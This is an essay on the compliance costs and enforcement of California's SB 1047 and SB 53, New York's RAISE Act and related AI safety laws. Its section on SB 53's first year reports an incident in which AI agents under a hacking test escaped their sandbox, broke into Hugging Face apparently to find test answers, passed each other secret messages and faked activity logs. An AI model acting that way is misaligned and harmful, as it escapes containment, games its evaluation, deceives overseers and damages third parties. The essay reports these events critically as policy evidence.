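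A compute threshold can also miss capable models. The coalition letter called the size test both too broad and too narrow, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. The committee's July 2025 analysis listed DeepSeek's R1 among modern frontier models, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Yet training the model R1 is built on took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. That estimate is based on DeepSeek's published figures of 37 billion parameters used at a time and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

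Fine-tuning is even harder to regulate by size. OpenAI has said, as the June 2024 analysis noted, that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing a model's behavior. That is about one token for every 65 million in GPT-4's reported training text. The committee doubted that anyone could vouch for a model's safety under all the fine-tuning that others might do below the threshold.

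The same analysis conceded that models trained on 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless." Its remedy was to let a new state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. That would have helped eventually, but it would have exempted models only as a class, after the agency had seen enough of them to be confident they were harmless. Until then, a developer whose model was harmless would still have had to pay to comply.

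Revenue is an even worse measure of danger than compute. Legislators used it because it shows how easily a company can afford the paperwork, but a company can earn $500 million from advertising or cloud storage without its models becoming any more hazardous. The revenue test makes sense as a way to keep costs off people who can't afford them, but it doesn't support the claim that the laws cost nothing if the risks are not real.

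Some of the duties grow with the danger, though. SB 1047's final text required protection against theft that was "appropriate in light of the risks," and appropriate safeguards before release. It prohibited a release only when there was an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they apply protective measures based on the answer. Under either text, a developer whose tests found nothing could spend less on safeguards. It would still have to pay for the tests and the plan, and under SB 1047 for an annual audit.

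### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 1047 did not specify how many deaths count as "mass casualties," while SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. The dollar thresholds are not directly comparable, because the laws count incidents differently. Suppose criminals use a model to attack ten power companies, doing $150 million in damage to each. Under SB 1047's final text, these could count together as a series of cyberattacks, and the $1.5 billion total would exceed the bill's $500 million threshold. SB 53 applies to a single incident, so if each attack counts separately, none comes close to its $1 billion threshold. A single attack that did $700 million in damage and hurt nobody would also have qualified under SB 1047 but would not qualify under SB 53.

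The laws also differ over how much the model has to contribute to the harm. Early versions of SB 1047 counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee thought this test would exclude too many harms. For example, the maker of a robot that stabbed several people could argue that a person could have done the same with a knife. The committee's amendment instead excluded harms resulting from publicly available information. SB 53 has a similar exclusion. It also does not count losses in the value of a company's shares, so a model that caused a $2 billion loss of this kind without damaging anything would not have caused a catastrophe under the law.

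In the New York Assembly, Bores was asked about the case of a crash that killed 87 people. The RAISE Act's threshold at the time was 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the crash would meet it only if at least 13 other people were seriously injured. Bores answered that developers can tell from the number what to plan for.

I take the answer to be right about how such a law works.

The threshold of a hundred deaths defines what a developer's safety plan must cover. The plan has to address disasters on that scale and may leave smaller ones to other rules. But if the threshold only defines what the plan must cover, it doesn't affect whether a developer has to write one. A developer certain that its model will never kill anyone still has to explain how it would avoid killing a hundred people.

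The final RAISE Act lowered the threshold to more than 50 people, the same as SB 53, so 87 deaths would meet it. But the incident must also involve a weapon, a cyberattack or autonomous crime, or a loss of control. An ordinary software fault that crashed a train would probably not qualify, however many people died.

Lowering the threshold from 100 casualties to 50 probably costs developers very little. A tester checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen runs the same experiments whether the outbreak would kill 60 people or 60,000. The amount of testing depends mostly on which dangerous abilities testers have to check for.

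### The limited duty exemption

For its first few months, SB 1047 contained a clause that made a developer's costs depend on how dangerous its model was. The March version called this a "positive safety determination" and required developers to decide before training whether they could make one. By April 30 it had become the "limited duty exemption," which developers could choose whether to claim.

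To qualify for the exemption under the June 5 text, a developer had to provide reasonable assurance that its model had no "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. A model had such a capability if it made one of the bill's listed harms significantly easier to cause, which is very nearly what the skeptics doubted that models could do. Someone who thinks that a chatbot gives a terrorist no more help than a search engine does already thinks that the chatbot has no hazardous capability, and a developer with that view could seek the exemption to lower its costs.

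A developer could claim the exemption at two points. Before training, it could do so if the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than a model that was already exempt or a smaller one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed office in the state's Department of Technology. (The June 5 amendments left a mistake here. The clause referred to benchmarks mentioned in the definition of a covered model, and the same amendments had just deleted them from that definition.)

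A developer at the frontier could not use this route, because no exempt model would be as capable as the one it was planning. Before training, it had to protect the weights, build in a shutdown capability and write a safety protocol. It could then train and test the model. If the tests supported an exemption, the developer had to send the division its methods and results within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after putting the model into commercial or public use. It was then exempt from most of the remaining duties, including the annual certifications, but still had to report some kinds of safety incident.

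Under the bill, a developer that wrongly but in good faith claimed an exemption before training avoided liability if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. A developer that discovered the error six months after training would have missed the deadline. An exemption also gave no protection if the developer had overlooked a risk that another developer of a comparable model or a recognized testing organization had already identified.

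Developers could train a model without an exemption if they took the required precautions, and could seek one afterward with a finished model to test. The bill's text therefore does not support the California Chamber of Commerce's argument, quoted in the June 2024 analysis, that a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had determined that the model was safe. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop developers from training frontier models at all.

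A better objection was that even a finished model is hard to clear of dangerous abilities. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, the usual statistical bound still allows a success rate of up to 1%. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers. The bill also counted abilities that would emerge only after outside experts had modified the model, and it added a "reasonable margin for safety." The coalition letter called the required certainty "impracticable if not impossible to obtain." Wiener's June 5 amendments softened the standard and specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. It remained unclear how much evidence would have been enough, and a cautious developer with a harmless model might have decided not to risk clearing it.

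The Assembly committee then removed the exemption, giving two reasons in its analysis. One was the Chamber's catch-22. The other was that the bill assumed models above a certain amount of compute to be "inherently risky," so it made little sense to exempt some of them. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the committee's remark, a page earlier, that such models might all be harmless. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the committee approved the bill as amended 8 to 0 on June 18, and the new text appeared two days later.

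Mowshowitz said the bill's opponents had killed a provision that purely narrowed it, because a developer that disliked the exemption could ignore it and follow the ordinary rules. Deleting it released no developer from any duty and put every model that might have qualified back under the full set. Developers also still faced the threat of perjury, since the committee's version required annual certifications under that penalty. The threat lasted until August, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Mowshowitz presumed the opponents had not realized what they were doing.

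He was right about the effect, but "killed" overstates the opponents' role. They wanted to defeat the whole bill, and their letter had called the exemption a change in terminology. The committee listed the exemption's removal among the amendments that would "clarify and strengthen" SB 1047, so it apparently wanted to remove it anyway, and the Chamber's complaint gave it a convenient argument.

If the risks were not real, the exemption could have saved developers a good deal of money. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers build models of roughly similar ability, that thorough testing costs $1 million, and that claiming an exemption by comparison with an existing model costs $20,000. If the most capable model passes its tests first and the other four qualify because they are weaker, the five developers spend $1.08 million in total instead of $5 million. The exemption would have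 made the no-cost argument closer to true, especially for developers behind the leaders, but not fully true, because someone would still have had to test each new level of ability.

SB 53 briefly had a similar provision. Its July 2025 version let a large developer leave models out of its safety protocol if they posed no material catastrophic risk, as long as it explained how it decided. In the September version, legislators again replaced a test of danger with a test of size. That version left out every model below the compute threshold, and the earlier exclusion no longer appears in the committee's list of what a safety framework must contain.

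### Start-ups and the falling price of compute

Supporters of these laws often say that start-ups are exempt. Whether this stays true as compute gets cheaper depends on which test a law uses. SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. These two thresholds are equal when 10^18 operations cost $1. If the price then falls by half, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and a model has to exceed that before the bill applies. Cheaper compute would therefore have let start-ups train larger models and stay exempt.

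A well-run Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. At a rental price of $3 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $208 million. At $1.44 an hour, they cost about $100 million. In August 2024 Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the cost would be below $100 million by January 2027. He also pointed out that the state agency could change the compute threshold, but only a new law could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the agency could have narrowed the bill's reach by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have brought in no new models.

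In an August 2024 letter, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) said that SB 1047's impact went "far beyond 'Big Tech'" and mentioned independent labs and academics who apply models to social problems. This looks overstated as a claim about who would owe a developer's duties, because those duties applied only to those who spent at least $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. People who rely on other companies' models could still have been harmed if those companies had withheld them, but they would not have owed the duties themselves.

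SB 53's compute threshold, by contrast, has no minimum cost attached, so it will cover smaller developers as compute gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price halves every two years, they will cost $12.5 million in six years, which a start-up could raise from a few investors. The start-up would then owe the short reports and the incident reports, but not the safety framework, because start-ups are exempt only from SB 53's most expensive duties. A start-up that belongs to a large company may not get even that exemption, because the revenue test includes a developer's affiliates.

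The revenue test also exempts some well-funded companies from the stricter duties. A start-up with no sales and $2 billion from investors could spend half of it on a single training run and remain in the lower tier. SB 1047 would have covered that model in full. Someone worried about catastrophe might reasonably think that such a start-up needs stricter rules than a company with high revenue, since having no product to protect may put it in more of a hurry.

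The number of models above SB 53's threshold will also almost certainly grow, though outsiders can only estimate the current count because developers seldom publish their training compute. The July 2025 analysis cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as models had in 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. Starting from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, this gives 10^27 in 2026 and 10^29 in 2030. A model just above the threshold in 2030 would have a thousandth of the compute of the largest models and could hardly be called a frontier model.

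The June 2024 analysis had already suggested that in five years it might make no sense to test models of 10^26 operations rigorously, when far larger ones existed. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If most models above 10^26 operations turn out to be harmless, their developers will keep filing reports on new ones until legislators pass another bill.

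## What developers must pay for even if nothing goes wrong

SB 53 requires large developers to do work before anyone can know whether their models are dangerous. A developer must first write and publish a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists ten subjects the plan must address. They include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

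With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must run an anonymous channel for safety staff to report dangers, and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. If it blacks out part of a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it must explain why and keep the original for five years.

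Even if none of its models could hurt anyone, a developer that releases three models in a year must produce about eight documents: a reviewed framework, three model reports and four summaries for the state.

### What survived from SB 1047

Most of SB 1047's duties before harm have a counterpart in the later laws, but usually a weaker one.

| Duty | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
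|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, public in redacted form | Public, reviewed every year | Public |
| Testing | Required before release | Developer explains whether and how it assesses risk | Developer discloses its risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Required |

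The annual audit was probably the most expensive SB 1047 requirement left out of SB 53. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a developer would also have had to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years. Storing the reports would have cost almost nothing, so most of the expense would have come from paying someone to inspect the developer every year. SB 53 originally required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025 to answer the bill's opponents. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the kinds of incident that developers must report. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its rule that companies renting out large computing clusters must check on their customers.

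The law kept whistleblower protection but narrowed it. The September amendments removed contractors, and the final text protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the late changes weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The changes also made the duty cheaper, since a company has fewer people to protect and fewer complaints to investigate.

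New York similarly reduced its requirements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 as requiring disclosures and incident reports and barring the release of models that posed certain risks. Lawmakers then rewrote it to resemble California's law.

In mid-2026, however, Illinois brought the audit back with a new law. According to KPMG (2026), the law shares its main requirements with California's and New York's, but it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among state bills that developers should write, publish and implement safety frameworks. A developer can presumably reuse most of its California framework in New York and Illinois, so the second and third laws should cost less to comply with than the first. The audit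 is an exception because California doesn't require one.

### Estimates from conversations and chatbots

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that complying with SB 1047 would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, an estimate based on conversations with people who knew what the required measures involve. Calvin did not break the figure down. A percentage may be the wrong way to express it, because writing a safety plan takes about as long for a $1 billion model as for a $100 million one. Testing may take longer if the bigger model has more abilities to check, but probably not ten times as long.

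For a June 2025 essay, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, used several leading language models to estimate from the text of the RAISE Act how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Rinehart concluded that initial compliance would effectively require a full-time employee. Working 40 hours a week all year comes to 2,080 hours, so the estimates equal roughly half to one and a third full-time employees in the first year and less than one in each later year.

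At an assumed $200 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $562,000, which is 0.56% of a $100 million training run. At $56.40 an hour, the blended wage California's economists used to estimate the cost of new privacy rules, the same work costs about $158,000. At $395 an hour, a market rate that Rinehart found for contract software engineers, it costs $1.1 million.

When the New York Assembly debated his bill, Bores told his colleagues that an opposition memo had found that it "would require one full-time employee to comply with." He mentioned the memo, apparently Rinehart's, several times in about 90 minutes of questions. The argument is attractive because opponents have a reason to exaggerate costs, so if even they estimated only one employee, the burden must be small.

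But this works only if the opponents know what compliance costs. Rinehart did not work for a frontier developer, and he was reporting what chatbots had told him. Bores's listeners could easily have thought the memo was based on a count of the work at an actual company. The chatbots' answers were probably also based on a different version of the bill. Rinehart described penalties of 5% and then 15% of compute costs, along with regular outside audits, while Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* gives the passed bill's penalties as $10 million and $30 million.

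The estimate doesn't support Rinehart's argument much either. He offered it as evidence that the bill would turn "a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden," but one employee is a modest burden for a company that spends $100 million on a single model. He also thought the spread in the models' answers showed how unpredictable the law would be in practice, but it may only show that chatbots are unpredictable. They might give just as wide a range for the cost of a rule that companies had followed for years.

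His objection to duplication was better. He asked why a developer whose safety protocols work should have to keep test records for five years, and why a model that has passed an independent audit should also have to meet a standard of reasonableness. Supporters can answer that an audit may miss something and that investigators will then need the records. But a developer whose model is harmless pays several times for the same reassurance.

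### Official figures

Three months earlier, Rinehart (2025) had tried the method on three other rules in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, comparing answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok with official estimates. Two were California privacy rules. The third, and the closest to SB 53, was a reporting rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days.

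The bureau estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies and expected between zero and 15 companies to be affected. Rinehart divided by 15 and got 333 hours per company, the lowest figure those estimates allow. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours. Several trade associations told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, told a trade publication that complying could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

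Rinehart wrote that the language models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources, but the numbers he reported are less consistent. For the first year of the federal rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, which is below the official figure, while Grok estimated 380 and Claude 1,140. ChatGPT's first-year range for one of the privacy rules was also mostly below the official range. All three models did predict higher continuing costs for the privacy rules than the state had. Rinehart acknowledged that all of the estimates were "heroic."

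Official estimates are an unreliable standard of comparison anyway. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found one paperwork estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high. Staff often relied on personal judgment, and agencies had few ways to check the estimates afterward.

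The table converts hours to dollars at $200 an hour.

| Rule | Who made the estimate, and how | Estimate | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Calvin, from conversations, for 80,000 Hours | Single-digit percentage of training cost | 1% to 9% |
| RAISE Act, apparently a draft | Rinehart, from language models, for AEI | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | 0.21% to 0.56% |
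| RAISE Act, apparently a draft | The same | 280 to 1,600 hours in later years | 0.06% to 0.32% |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Bureau of Industry and Security, divided among 15 companies | 333 hours a year | 0.07% |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Rinehart, from language models | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | 0.06% to 0.23% |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Wan, in an interview | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 0.57% to 0.82% |

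Calvin's estimate is the highest in the table, even though he supported the bill. The most likely reason is that he included the cost of the tests themselves. The estimates in hours count only staff time and leave out the computing power used in testing and any fees for outside evaluators. For SB 53, the hourly estimates are probably the better guide, because the law mostly requires a developer to describe its testing. None of these figures comes from a developer's own records. A record of the hours one covered company has spent on SB 53 since January would be better evidence than all of them.

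Brookings counts five to eight companies large enough for SB 53's full duties. At $562,000 each, the total for the industry would be $2.8 million to $4.5 million in the first year. (Brookings also wrote that no existing model had reached the compute threshold, in which case the total would have been close to zero at first. Outside analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that a few already had.)

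A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature estimated that an earlier version of SB 53 would also cost the state's Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year. If these figures are roughly right, taxpayers could spend about as much administering the law as developers spend complying with it. The no-cost argument is only about developers, so the state's costs count only against the broader claim that the law costs nobody anything.

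### Cheaper laws that fit the argument worse

According to the United States Studies Centre, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. Legislators dropped the general duty of reasonable care, the provision critics had feared most, and this removed most of the cost that depends on whether the risks are real.

Suppose a developer puts its expected liability for catastrophes under a law like SB 1047 at $1 million a year, and paperwork and testing cost it another $1 million. If it then learns that the risks are fictional, its expected cost falls by half. Under a law like SB 53, the same developer might pay $562,000 for paperwork and expect to pay nothing for catastrophes themselves, so learning that the risks are fictional would save it nothing. The second law costs it less whatever it believes about the risks, but Calvin's argument works only for the first.

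According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company that considers the danger negligible could therefore save money by writing a short framework, promising a few tests and performing them. Its costs would then depend on how seriously it takes the risk. It would still have to describe the risk carefully, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law excuses a mistaken statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief that the danger is zero would not be enough by itself.

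SB 53 is also cheap because hardly anyone checks whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger law, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Verification would add a cost, because an auditor who reads the framework, interviews staff and repeats some of the tests has to be paid even if everything is in order.

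### "They already do it"

Supporters usually answer all these estimates as Wiener did at the June 2024 hearing, by saying that the large developers are already doing the work. Brookings says much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow," and reports that Anthropic endorsed the final version partly because it matched what the company already did.

The answer is correct as accounting. If a developer would spend $3 million on tests and publications without a law and $3.3 million with one, the law costs it $300,000. SB 53 keeps the difference small by letting a developer include the required information in a new model's system card instead of writing a separate transparency report.

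But doing something because the law requires it usually costs more than doing it voluntarily, partly because of the administrative work. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that covered developers prepare protocols for identifying and reporting critical safety incidents, and says they may need to revise their personnel policies, employment agreements and internal reporting channels. A company can run excellent safety tests without doing any of this. Lawyers also have to read the framework more carefully once breaking a promise in it can cost $1 million.

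R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could also reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 lets developers redact both kinds of information, so they will probably pay for the work of deciding what to redact and defending those decisions. They could still redact too little and disclose something sensitive.

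The larger difference is that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a recent assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Under SB 53 a developer may still weaken its framework, but it must follow the existing one until it publishes and justifies the change.

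Calvin wanted the law because competitive pressure, he told 80,000 Hours, makes it easy for good intentions to "go out the window pretty quickly." He also said that companies often want regulators to require what they are already doing and let them certify it themselves. If he is right about the pressure, the law costs developers little as long as they would have kept their promises anyway, and more once they would rather break them. Supporters can reasonably say that the extra cost is worth paying, but they can't say both that the law will hold developers to their commitments when it matters and that it will never make them do anything they wouldn't have done.

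Some opponents of heavier regulation now accept this trade. In October 2026, sixteen months after Rinehart's essay, the American Enterprise Institute published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison of the three states' laws. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### SB 53 in its first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan the company publishes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards to keep models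 with that rating from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous." Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

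The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed its own plan. Nobody had claimed that the model harmed anyone, but the possible penalties ran into the millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem. He called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets," since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have clarified the sentence at issue before releasing the model, which would have taken a few hours of legal work and drawn some public criticism.

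A much more serious event in the summer triggered no reporting duty. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's investigation found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack.

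At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but according to the committee's analysis, the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. So there was at least an argument for reporting, though it would have required showing that stealing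 the answers to a test made a disaster with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely.

The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to an 18-day window. It had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal right of access would have been harder to restrict, but would also have cost more than SB 53's paperwork.

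Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, which had helped write SB 53, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law had been in effect for more than seven months. By January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first anonymized summary of incident reports, and the attorney general must produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

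*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists basic questions about SB 53 that California is still working out, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. Until the state answers them, developers have to guess how much detail is enough, so cautious ones will write more than they need to and others will risk writing too little.

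OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. After the hack, it asked California to amend a later law, SB 53, "to expand safeguards," Chen (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Newsom has since signed two bills that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

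On November 18 his administration went much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and verified plans for shutting models down. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. None of this binds developers yet. If legislators adopt it, they will restore, in a stronger form, the audit and the shutdown capability that disappeared with SB 1047, and one full-time employee will no longer be a plausible estimate of the work.

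## How liability for rare disasters can change behaviour when none occurs

Critics of SB 1047 predicted a chilling effect on AI, meaning that developers would give up lawful and useful work for fear of legal trouble. They said the bill threatened penalties in the millions, let the attorney general enforce it before anything had gone wrong, and set a standard so vague that developers would have to guess how a court would read it. Drivers would react similarly to a road whose only speed limit was "reasonable speed" if police could fine them a tenth of the price of their car for breaking it. Many would drive slower than the road required, even if nobody had ever crashed there.

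Suppose a developer has trained a harmless model for $100 million, so its maximum first penalty is $10 million. It has already spent $1 million on testing, and its lawyers see a 5% chance that the attorney general will sue and win the full amount. Another $200,000 of tests and paperwork would cut that chance to 2%. This would reduce the expected penalty by $300,000, so the developer does the extra work, although it makes nobody safer. Now suppose the state can sue only after a disaster, and the developer puts the chance of one at 1 in 10,000. Even if the state were sure to win, the expected penalty would be $1,000, and spending $200,000 to reduce it would make no sense. How much a penalty changes the behaviour of a developer with a harmless model therefore depends heavily on whether the state has to wait for harm before it can sue.

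### "Reasonable assurance" and reasonable care

Until August 2024, SB 1047 required a safety protocol that would "provide reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, complained to Wiener that the bill specified only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty." Courts might eventually clarify what it did mean, but the firm expected a "chilling effect" until then.

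Other opponents exaggerated the standard. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a common claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible." *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, claims that developers would have to imagine "every conceivable negative outcome" of anyone using their tool. The text of the bill refutes these claims, but it doesn't answer Andreessen Horowitz's objection, because developers who know they don't have to guarantee safety still don't know how much care is enough.

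Brookings expected the August switch to reasonable care to make the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, for example, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. By this test, a filter that removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $500 million disaster is worth $5,000, so a developer that declines to spend $1 million on it is not negligent. If the risk is nil, reasonable care requires no precautions, which supports the no-cost argument.

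A court would estimate the probability of a disaster after it had happened, when it is easy to think anyone could have seen it coming. Judges know from centuries of precedent what question to ask, but none of that precedent concerns what a careful developer does before releasing a language model.

Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center and one of the bill's earliest critics, thought the August text was still unclear. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that critical harm could involve a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on infrastructure. He wrote that users can trick nearly any model into giving something like that, and that courts would have to decide what counted as precise. He left out that the instructions mattered only if the attack caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. He feared that developers would face "in essence,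 strict liability," because a good safety plan would be only one factor a jury could consider.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, had the opposite worry about an earlier and stricter version of the bill. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to prove that a developer's precautions fell short if nobody had yet thought of better ones. So one careful reader expected courts to hold developers liable almost automatically, while Weil expected the attorney general to have trouble winning at all. They were reading different drafts, but their disagreement is still good evidence that a developer's lawyers would have had to guess how courts would rule.

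### Statements under penalty of perjury

The early bill also required developers to certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. In a letter signed by about 140 start-ups, the start-up investor Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). It also argued that the people who misuse a model should be responsible for that misuse.

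The claim about jail was false. Wiener (2024) called it a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and explained that perjury requires a deliberate lie: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings agreed and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win convictions because intent is hard to prove.

Chamber of Progress pointed out that perjury carries up to four years in prison and repeated an example from Ball, in which an attacker who writes broken English has a chatbot compose a polished email and uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant, exposing the chatbot's developer to a perjury investigation. But perjury depends on what the developer knew when it signed the certificate, so someone's misuse of the chatbot a year later can't make an honest statement perjury. A prosecutor could still investigate, which would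 cost the developer money even if the case failed.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the complaint. In its August letter, the firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but it was more concerned about what the certificate had to contain. A company officer had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. These are matters of judgment, and an officer might worry about leaving out a remote but terrible possibility. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative.

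That prediction is believable, even for developers who think the risks are fictional. Such a developer could honestly certify that its model gives no help with pathogens, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise it to mention pathogens anyway. The extra pages would cost little. Fear of prison might matter more, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as a company can pass on a fine. But American chief executives have certified their companies' financial reports under threat of prison since 2002, and companies still find people willing to sign.

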